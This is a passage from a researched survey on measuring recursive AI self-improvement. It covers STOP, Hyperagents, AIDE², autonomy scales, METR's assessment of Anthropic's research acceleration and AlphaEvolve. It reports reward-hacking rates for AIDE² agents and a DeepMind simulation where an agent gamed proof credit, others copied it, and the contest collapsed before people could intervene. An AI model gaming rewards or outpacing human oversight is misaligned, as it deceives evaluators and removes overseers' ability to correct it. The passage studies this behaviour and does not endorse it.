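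*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this kind of control can change a result. A coding agent wrote and repaired robot skills in a simulator. Sessions that inherited the previous version and its test record beat rewriting from scratch in all eight campaigns, but won only five to three against the best of several fresh attempts. Most of the advantage remained in three further campaigns where sessions could see the old version but not the test feedback, so the agent had benefited mainly from having an earlier version to build on. Bai and colleagues do not claim that the agent became better at improving skills, since its weights, instructions and methods never changed.

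Finally, the test must be independent of the process it evaluates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a system can accept a series of changes that each raise its score under a time limit, while the number of tasks it could solve with unlimited time falls. The time limit hides this loss because a task the system solves too slowly counts the same as one it cannot solve. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the problem. Experimenters also need a final set of tasks that played no part in choosing between versions.

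Even a perfect comparison shows only that the new improver is better. If an engineer wrote it, the improvement isn't recursive, so the experimenters also need records showing that the system produced the revision and used it.

Another approach, used in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), is to compare successive rounds by the work they take. The paper's example is a program that builds an index of words. Each round makes two more words findable within a fixed amount of work, and takes less work than the round before. This pattern alone could have other causes, but undoing the first division that a round made in the index makes the next round take as much work as that one did, which shows that the index produced the saving. This approach suits systems where someone can undo a single change, and it does not require a second complete run.

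### STOP

Researchers tried an early version of the comparison in 2023. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program, the seed improver, that asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the seed improver its own code to improve. Each new improver came from the one before it:

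Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

L is the language model, which never changes, and û is the average score an improver achieves on a set of tasks. Average performance rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which are weaker models.

Zelikman and colleagues compared one of the better improvers with the seed on five tasks that had not been used to develop the improver. Both started from the same solutions.

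| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT, a logic puzzle | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut, dividing a network | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence that the system produced a better improver of task solutions, though it rests on a single improver and five small tasks. Some of the gain may also come from the improved version using more of the same budget. The seed requests suggestions once and keeps the best, while the improved version continues until it runs out of calls or stops making progress.

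STOP did not test whether the improved improver was better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that gets better at other tasks may not get better at rewriting itself. They also say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stayed the same. Keeping the model fixed limits which part of the system could improve, but it does not determine whether that part improved recursively.

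### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because both its tests and its self-edits involve coding. If the tests were about poetry, getting better at poetry would not necessarily make it better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the need for this overlap. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can edit any part of the program, including itself.

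They first ran the system on two jobs, which were predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Then they tested whether the resulting meta agents could help with a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems:

1. Choose which parts of a hyperagent to carry over from the earlier runs.
2. Freeze the meta agent, so that it can improve task agents but not itself.
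3. Let it generate up to 50 new task agents.
4. Subtract the starting agent's score on a separate test from the score of the best new agent.

The result is "improvement@50". The figures are medians over five runs, on a scale where 1 means that the agent graded every solution correctly.

| Carried over | Improvement@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
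| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The most important rows are "nothing" and "meta agent only", because they start from the same task agent and differ only in the improver. In this comparison, the improver is frozen, the subject is new, and the system itself produced the meta agent being tested. It meets Han and colleagues' conditions better than STOP does, and the difference is large.

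Comparing 0.620 with zero overstates the result. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so an improver could gain a lot just by fixing that. The budget was set as a number of new agents, so the computation used could still differ, and it excluded the 100 rounds that each earlier run had taken.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. Hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experience from other subjects gave a frozen meta agent a big advantage, but most of it disappeared once the inexperienced agent could revise itself too. Zhang and colleagues accept that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, the underlying models and the rules for judging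 and selecting agents all stayed fixed.

### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that tries to improve agents that do AI research. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, with a fixed amount of money for each task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the research agent's grade on data the research agent cannot see.

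In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the staff-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the run had not covered. The rate of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended job, fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one.

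These are strong results, but the staff-built agent did all the rewriting during those eight days. Each accepted research agent became the next one to be rewritten, and none of them took over the outer loop. Liu and colleagues write that an improvement mechanism passes to later generations only if they run the revised procedure, which did not happen here. In Han and colleagues' terms, the run shows a large and lasting gain in the learner. This is confusing because the learner is itself a tool for improving AI code.

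Srikanth and colleagues then ran the missing comparison, which they call the "ignition test". They had the agent from step 47 of the run improve its own code in one arm, and had the staff-built agent improve that same code in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

The average grade was 0.780 when the agent improved itself and 0.782 when the staff-built agent improved it. The self-improving arm got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the other arm after about 40, but the runs varied too much for three per arm to show whether self-improvement was faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

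AIDE²'s ignition test was the closest of the three systems' tests to the original idea of recursion, because the improver worked on its own code. STOP's comparison used ordinary programming problems, and the one in *Hyperagents* used agents that grade mathematics. The revised improver showed a clear advantage in both of these comparisons, but not in the ignition test.

### Whether the controls ask too much

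If a small company cannot afford to settle the question for one agent's code, it is hard to see how anyone could settle it for a leading AI developer. The developer would have to build a new model twice from the same starting point with the same staff, data and chips, once using its old AI tools and once using its new ones. Luo and colleagues report that none of the studies of physical systems they reviewed isolated a gain due to recursion. A critic could reasonably object that a standard almost nobody can meet is useless for classifying real cases and might lead people to dismiss a feedback loop that is already running.

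Readers risk dismissing real improvements when they treat a missing test as a negative result. Han and colleagues' levels describe how much someone has shown, so an untested company stays at L2 at most, even if its AI is a much better improver than it was a year ago. The objection is more convincing against stricter schemes. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reserves its highest level for systems in which an independent evaluator has confirmed the gain, so two identical systems could be at different levels because only one had the money for a test.

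Looser definitions avoid the expense but still need evidence. Burtsev's definition, for example, requires measuring the strength of the feedback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires only that the improvements from one cycle increase the capacity for further improvement, and warns that a growing role for AI does not demonstrate this. Yampolskiy would have called the work of a mixed team of people and AI "indirect" recursive improvement, though he doubted it was really self-improvement while the scientists stayed the same.

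Companies can also run the comparison on a small scale. Anthropic already comes close to doing this by testing how much each new Claude model speeds up the training of a small AI model. The rising speed-ups are good evidence that newer models are better at improving training code, but they do not show how much earlier Claude models contributed to that change, because people and additional computing power also went into building the newer ones.

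An investigator can establish structural recursion at a company without a rerun, by using records to trace which AI-written changes went into the tools that built the next model. A company or government deciding on precautions may have good reason to act on that evidence, especially if research is also speeding up. Someone classifying the case should say that AI-written changes now shape later rounds of development and, unless a controlled test exists, that nobody knows how much those changes improve them.

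## Grading how much of the work people still do

Records of which AI-written changes went into a company's tools can also show where people intervened. Several papers from 2026 convert the share of work done by people into an autonomy level, a number for how much of the improvement process runs without them. Their scales look similar but count different kinds of human work.

### Which decisions people have handed over

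In September 2026, Duan and 34 other researchers, some of them at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They grade a system by which decisions about its improvement it makes itself. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes five levels:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
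3. AI decides what it learns next.
4. AI decides how it adapts after deployment.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

Suppose a model is bad at long division. At Level 1, an engineer notices this and has the model generate practice problems. At Level 2, the model finds the weakness in its test results and chooses the remedy. At Level 3, it decides whether arithmetic is worth learning next. At Level 4, it also learns from mistakes it makes with real users. At Level 5, it could replace the method it uses to find weaknesses.

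People can still have a lot of power at Level 5. Duan and colleagues allow them to set objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto releases.

Duan and colleagues placed 75.4% of 491 papers at Levels 1 and 2, and only 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Up to Level 4, a system rises by making more decisions, but Level 5 depends on what it can change. The systems at Level 5 are therefore not necessarily the most independent. A small program that rewrites its own improvement procedure, as STOP does, would seem to qualify even if people chose all its tasks.

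### Where rewards and practice come from

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) grades only the training of a model, based on where its rewards come from and who provides the tasks and environments in which it practises.

| Level | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A person provides an answer, preference or judgement for each training example | Experts write a solution to every problem |
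| L1 | A reusable judge applies human criteria to many examples | A reward model trained on people's preferences |
| L2 | Rewards come mainly from other sources, such as the model's confidence or results in an environment, but most tasks still come from outside | The rules of a game determine who won |
| L3 | The system generates, finds or selects its tasks or environments as it learns, while people set broad goals | A model writes its own coding problems |
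| L4 | Rewards, tasks and the model adapt to each other, while people provide the purpose, safety limits and independent oversight | Yang and colleagues describe this as an idealised loop |

Training in which a computer tests millions of programs with nobody watching is still L0 if someone had to write separate tests for each problem, because every new problem needs new tests. A reward based on the rules of chess belongs at L2 because the same rules can be used to judge any number of new games. Liu and colleagues sort feedback by what drives improvement, and their scheme would count both rewards as environment-grounded.

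The ladder grades sources of supervision, so one system can be at several levels. Ordinary training on human preferences is at L0 when people compare answers and at L1 when a reward model applies what it learned from those comparisons. ZeroGUI trains agents to operate apps. Its tasks are at L3 because an AI proposes them, but its rewards are at L1 because an AI judge scores screenshots of the attempts. In such cases, Yang and colleagues name the part that has become less dependent on people and note the human input that remains.

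A higher level does not mean a better system, so Yang and colleagues do not present the ladder as a measure of capability, reliability or alignment. For example, rewarding a model for confidence can reinforce mistakes it makes consistently, and the tasks a system generates may be too easy or impossible to solve.

### One grade or several

A single grade for how much of the work people still do cannot reflect both the hours they work and the decisions they make. Suppose a researcher asks an agent on Friday to make a model better at summarising medical notes. The agent runs 300 training experiments over the weekend, and on Monday she reads the results and picks the version to keep. The process is almost fully automatic if measured by hours of work, but she still chose the goal and the final version, and a useless goal would have wasted all 300 experiments.

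A researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) sees the same division in real AI development. People still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

OpenAI's "RSI Index" is also easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July 2026, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5, on tasks such as debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an explainer on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), notes that the score does not mean RSI is 57.9% complete. OpenAI has not published all the tasks or the formula that combines them. A model could also raise its score while people still chose every goal.

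*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open language model with about 7 billion weights and grades each kind of work on it separately. The researchers directed groups of AI agents throughout development. Nine core contributors then rated how independently the agents had worked on 11 kinds of task, from L1 to L5. Experiments, monitoring and deployment received higher ratings than the design of the architecture and learning algorithms. Only one of the 99 ratings was an L5.

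The team's choice of attention mechanism may help explain the difference. The team trained several versions of the model on 10 billion tokens each. One version had the lowest prediction error, 1.92, while another had an error of 1.93 but processed text the fastest. An agent could run all these trials, but choosing the faster version meant deciding that the extra speed was worth a slightly higher error.

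The ratings are nine people's opinions of their own project, so small differences between tasks mean little. The broad pattern is more believable because Anthropic and OpenAI also report that AI does more of the execution than of the choosing.

Averaging such ratings would lose most of the information in them. Suppose agents on one project are rated 5 for data, 5 for experiments, 5 for deployment and 1 for design, while agents on another are rated 4 for everything. Both projects average 4, but the first needs people only for design, where agents can do little without them, while the second needs some human help with every kind of work. Duan and colleagues' single grade is practical for sorting 491 papers, but separate grades are worth the extra effort in one important case.

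Even a grade for each stage may not show how people and agents divided the work within it. In *ZGCM-1*'s data work, agents repeatedly revised the programs that filtered training examples, but people spot-checked the results. It therefore helps to record who chose the goal, who did the work and who judged it at each stage.

### Autonomy is not recursion

A loop can run without people and still never improve the agent that makes the improvements. 虎嗅网 reports that AIDE² ran unattended for eight days, but the same staff-built agent did all the rewriting.

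*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomy in doing a task from autonomy in getting better at it. A robot may sort parcels all day without help, while people collect its training data, work out why it drops things and decide which updates to install. Most systems that improve themselves still use a fixed procedure to do so.

Zhou and colleagues' scale mostly measures what a robot improves and across how many tasks, although it resembles an autonomy scale. A robot at L0 makes no lasting change on its own. At L1 it improves how it does one task, and at L2 it also changes its improvement procedure for that task. L3 and L4 extend L1 and L2 to several tasks, and L5 requires independent evidence that the robot has become better at improving. An L4 on this scale has very little in common with an L4 on Yang and colleagues' ladder, so a level is ambiguous unless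 the scale is named.

A loop with people in it can also compound. In Burtsev's model, this happens when the recursive reproduction number, R = χa/σ, is above 1. Here a is how much a stronger AI could add to later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives the whole development process, and σ is how quickly research gets harder.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a = 1.5 and σ = 1 at two laboratories. At the first, people review the AI's work efficiently and put 80% of the possible gain to use, so R = 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and gains grow. The second has no human reviewers, but so much of its AI's output fails automatic evaluation that it puts only half the possible gain to use, so R = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and gains fade. One laboratory can therefore be more autonomous than another but less recursive.

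Zhou and colleagues do not count a system as self-improving if people write changes into it. This rule makes sense for deciding whether a robot improved itself, but it would exclude the first laboratory, whose gains are compounding. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by recording human involvement separately from their evidence levels, so they can compare a robot that gets help with a simulated one that does not.

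AI research can progress quickly while people still direct it, as they do at Anthropic. METR estimates, with uncertainty, that AI help accounts for most of the company's recent acceleration. This does not establish that the gains compound, and Salvaggio says Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

### The case for keeping people in

Duan and colleagues' scale grades a system higher as people hand over more decisions to it. A low grade may reflect immaturity or a deliberate choice to keep people involved. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) argues for "co-improvement", in which people build the first AI system and then do research with it, so that each makes the other more capable.

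Proponents of collaboration between people and AI expect it to be faster than pursuing full automation, because people and AI are currently good at different things and AI is not ready to do the research alone. Past breakthroughs often combined new data with a new method. For example, the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet neural network together changed computer vision. Finding such combinations took researchers many failed attempts, and a good AI collaborator could shorten the search.

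Weston and Foerster also expect joint research by people and AI to be safer than autonomous AI research. People who take part in every step can see where the research is heading and change its direction. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need. Joint research could also produce better safety methods, and they even hope for provably safe AI.

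Many researchers already work with AI assistants, but Weston and Foerster want developers to make AI better at research collaboration. They argue that AI became good at coding because developers put a lot of effort into it, and they want a similar effort for collaboration, with tests and training data for skills such as choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors.

The position paper on co-improvement contains no experiment comparing it with full automation. Anthropic's later evidence on speed is mixed. Its models seldom improved on researchers' good decisions, which suggests that people still had something to add. But its agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem, though the agents worked many more hours.

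Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, which would weaken the argument from speed. The argument from safety would remain, because people may want to steer a system that is better at research than they are. But steering it would slow progress, and they might also find the research harder to follow.

Co-improvement is also relevant to whether a team of human scientists and AI can be said to improve itself. Yampolskiy doubted that it could while the scientists stayed the same, but Weston and Foerster want the scientists to get better too.

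### Competition and speed

Competition could lead companies to remove people from the loop even if every company would rather keep them. Booth (2026) reports in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that AI companies are racing to automate their research. Conitzer analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice.

Suppose a company that drops human review will overtake a rival that keeps it. If both companies care mainly about being ahead, both will drop it, even though both might have preferred that neither did. But if each believes that unreviewed AI would probably ruin its own maker, each has a reason to keep human review whatever its rival does. Whether competition leads companies to drop review therefore depends on how dangerous they think unreviewed AI is.

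In Burtsev's model, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle, however fast research goes. Human review could therefore slow growth by lengthening the cycle. With R = 1.2, a gain takes nearly four cycles to double, which is about 11 months if a cycle takes three months, but 23 months if review stretches it to six.

Reviewers may also be unable to keep up with the AI. Suppose the AI at the first laboratory starts to produce twice as many useful ideas, but its reviewers can adopt only as many as before. If nothing else changes, χ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and R from 1.2 to 0.6, so gains fade instead of growing. Managers would then have a strong reason to let some changes through without review.

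Sometimes people are too slow to intervene. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the trick appeared, before any person had read the complaints.

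The experiment was isolated, so the researchers could accept the risk of letting it run. It had a monitor and a way to report problems, and a scale that measures only whether people oversee a process would have counted both as oversight. A useful grade must also reflect whether the researchers could have intervened before the outcome was settled.

These pressures are weakest for rare, important decisions, such as choosing goals, protecting tests and approving releases. Duan and colleagues leave these decisions to people at Level 5. Checking every change is much harder to sustain, and people at Anthropic already cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

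## Telling recursive self-improvement from ordinary AI-assisted progress

People have used computers to build better computers for decades. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on older ones, and a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can compile its own next version. These tools help to improve themselves, but they never caused runaway progress. People still supplied nearly all the ideas, and as good ideas got harder to find, the industry kept up its pace by hiring more people and buying more machines.

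AI would change this pattern if its help grew fast enough to replace that extra effort. Progress would then hold steady or speed up without faster growth in staff or chips. Writers disagree about which sign of this change to look for.

### Four places to draw the line

In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cites Anthropic's charts of AI's growing share of research as a sign that full autonomy is getting close. If we defined recursive self-improvement as AI doing most of the work, we would include a laboratory whose agents design, run and interpret nearly all the experiments behind their successors. We would also include a company whose agents write 95% of the training code while people supply every idea that makes the models better. We would exclude a model that does 1% of the work,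 even if it discovers a training method that makes its successor a much better researcher.

Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement requires that AI no longer need people. This includes a model that designs and trains its successor unaided, even if the successor is hardly any better. It leaves out a company whose gains compound while its staff approve every release. That is a serious omission, because such a company could pull far ahead of its rivals.

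Liu and colleagues count a process as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if its gains reach the system making the improvements. A coding agent that speeds up a training run qualifies if the resulting model goes on to find better speed-ups. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, defines RSI more loosely as "when AI systems help train their successors". Compilers are a problem for both definitions, because a faster compiler helps programmers produce the next one. A definition based only on whether gains feed back could therefore include fifty years of ordinary computing. It also needs a measure of how strong the feedback is, such as Burtsev's reproduction number.

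The last candidate is acceleration, which Forethought uses to define a software intelligence explosion. It considers limited computing power and long training runs the main obstacles to one. Under this test, a company whose AI researchers make each advance faster than the one before would count, but so would a company that simply doubled its spending on chips. The test excludes a strong feedback loop that only just offsets the growing difficulty of research. Progress in that case would look steady, but would slow sharply without the AI.

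Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" addresses the spending problem with a condition about causes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the April 2026 wording, which requires progress at double the rate expected without significant AI contributions. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, is substantially responsible. The paper adds that the earlier trend used for comparison must come from a fixed period. If progress speeds up by 20% every year and analysts always compare it with the year before, they find a 1.2-fold speedup each time, even though progress after four years is more than twice as fast as at the start.

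Feedback into the next round is closest to what "recursive" means, but acceleration is much easier to measure, so the debate has mostly been about acceleration since the autumn of 2026.

### One speed-up or many

Suppose two companies each adopt an AI tool that doubles the speed of their research. The first company's tool never improves. The second company's research produces a successor each year that adds another 20% to its research speed.

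| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with the one-off tool | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed with the compounding tool | 2 | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| Total progress with the one-off tool, in old years | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total progress with the compounding tool, in old years | 2 | 4.4 | 7.28 |

In the first year the companies look identical because the second company's research has not yet produced a successor. An outsider could have accurate surveys, code counts and benchmarks and still be unable to tell them apart. By the end of the second year, their total progress differs by only 10%, which an outsider could easily miss.

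Real data would be harder to interpret. Staff usually take months to learn a new tool, so a one-off gain can arrive gradually and look like compounding. The 20% increases could also come from engineers improving the tool by hand, in which case the gains would compound without being recursive. To tell whether they are recursive, someone would have to estimate how good each successor would have been if the previous tool had not helped to build it.

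A recursive process can also level off. If the successors add 20%, then 10%, then 5%, speed rises from 2 to 2.4, 2.64 and about 2.77. Each tool helped make the next, but there is no explosion because the gains shrink.

The example leaves out the growing difficulty of research, which Cotra (2026) considers important in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at its new speed. On this view, the benefit of a one-off tool fades. If a company's research stayed twice as fast for several years while its staff and chips grew as before, that would be evidence that its AI help had kept growing.

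### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, tries to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks at the company and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Salvaggio calls the study "commissioned". Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

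METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The speeds of 2 and 2.4 in the example of the two companies both fall inside that interval. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The newest models also score close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

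METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Causes other than AI probably also mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in the rate of progress, the rate without AI would now be about 1.2 times the old one.

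Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models, but could not describe them publicly. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

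Bot Mutiny also reports limits on the study's independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety work. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

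Mowshowitz accepts that the public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and including them does raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before Mythos. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models are just other versions of public ones, which would leave fewer independent data points. A jump followed by a smaller change of pace is a reasonable reading, and it would mean that part of the doubling was a one-off gain.

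### From acceleration to recursion

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, works this out as follows:

1. Progress depends on software and on training compute. If each used to supply half of it, and compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
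2. Finding better software takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour gets a boost, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Because discoveries get harder as research goes faster, the figure by now should be higher still, perhaps about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but self-reports like these are weak confirmation. Anthropic's own earlier estimate implied that doubling progress would take a gain of about 40 times, far more than its staff report.

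Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Even a large, well-measured gain in labour therefore does not establish recursion, because the other two links must also hold.

Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. The second link also looks stronger. Progress roughly doubled even though computing power did not grow faster, which counts against the view that a shortage of chips would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. That shortage could still matter later. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson has learned least about the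 third link. Some of the recent speed-up came because progress had become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so a given amount of effort may produce more than he had assumed.

He reasonably concludes that AI could automate its own research sooner than he expected, but that whether progress then accelerates "still could go either way." Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up would bring superintelligence within a year. But METR's figures cover only about one year of faster progress, the period when a one-off gain and a compounding one are hardest to tell apart.

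A study like METR's can show that progress has sped up and that computing power is not the reason. With enough access, it can also estimate how much of the speed-up comes from AI. To show recursion, METR would also need to know how much better Claude became at AI research because earlier versions helped build it. That requires either a controlled comparison or several more years of data in which AI's contribution keeps growing. METR gives no separate figures for the stages of model training, so readers cannot tell whether the gains came through data, training code or something else.

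### The dispute over whether it has begun

Anthropic's statement "We are not there yet" is correct by the company's own definition. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The strongest objection to the definition is that it is met too late, because a company could be developing AI several times as fast as before without meeting it.

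Anthropic tracks acceleration separately. Cotra notes that the company's stock-market filing said it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while she thinks it already has. Whether it has depends partly on how the threshold is worded. The July 2026 version sets it at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, and METR's central estimate is roughly that. The April version compares progress with what would happen now without AI. If progress without AI would now be 1.2 times the old rate, then twice the old rate is only about 1.7 times (2/1.2) the rate without AI, which is below the threshold.

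Anthropic's public and private statements also differ in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic told the public in an August report that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. In the private version of that report, the company's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above twofold "seems plausible".

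OpenAI says it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, meaning that AI accelerates AI development. gentic.news' *OpenAI Signals Recursive Self-Improvement Is Emerging Now* notes that OpenAI gave no evidence with the statement. OpenAI has since released figures on its agents' work, and its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, adds its own version of the capabilities index. John Thickstun has observed that models have helped write their successors' code for years. This is still a good answer to OpenAI, because it means such help alone cannot be an early sign of anything new. OpenAI's claim is stronger if "early signs" means that the help now speeds up progress measurably. Evidence that the help keeps growing because of earlier help would strengthen the claim further.

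Sceptics emphasise that people still choose the targets and check the results. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, makes this case in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Yang argues that the self-improvement loop may stop after one round if AI cannot tell a good result from a bad one. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI can improve itself unattended, but a weaker one to the claim that gains are compounding at a company, because staff can judge the results and keep the loop going, at least until they become the bottleneck.

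Salvaggio's doubt about work that a program cannot grade also applies to METR's benchmarks, and METR limits its own estimate to well-specified tasks for a similar reason. In METR's defense, many of the tasks in building AI are easy to grade, such as making training code run faster, and METR relied on more than benchmarks. But choosing what to research is not easy to grade, and agents did badly at it when they tried to answer the questions behind unpublished papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which describes that experiment, calls the evidence preliminary and warns that it might not clarify how far AI is accelerating research.

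The speed of recent change counts against the sceptics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025, experts and skilled forecasters gave only an 8–20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR's central estimate is only a doubling of the pace, and it measures benchmark scores rather than effective compute, but it came little more than a year after those forecasts. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

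Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, tells Schlak that solutions exist for all the remaining obstacles and only need refining. He has a financial interest in this being true, since his company has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI. Yet he puts the chance of having such an AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

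## Classifying real cases and choosing a scheme

Clune's odds are for an AI that nobody has built yet, but companies say some existing systems improve AI. Three cases cover most of the channels: a coding agent that tunes Google's software and chips, a model that OpenAI says helped create itself, and a family of models whose training text was nearly half written by other AI.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025) is an agent that searches for better algorithms. Two Gemini models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and a database supplies the best ones to later prompts as starting points.

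People do a lot of work around this loop. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies the instructions, initial code and evaluator. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the work after setup, in which the researchers ran a small search, worked out why its results lagged on measures the search had not optimised, and then ran a larger one, which often brought new bottlenecks to fix.

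By May 2025, AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training code. The operation ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of training time, since running 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of the operation's own time.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. In chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and engineers adopted the change for an upcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip. Conventional design software independently found the same unnecessary bits at a later step, so the chip would probably have improved anyway.

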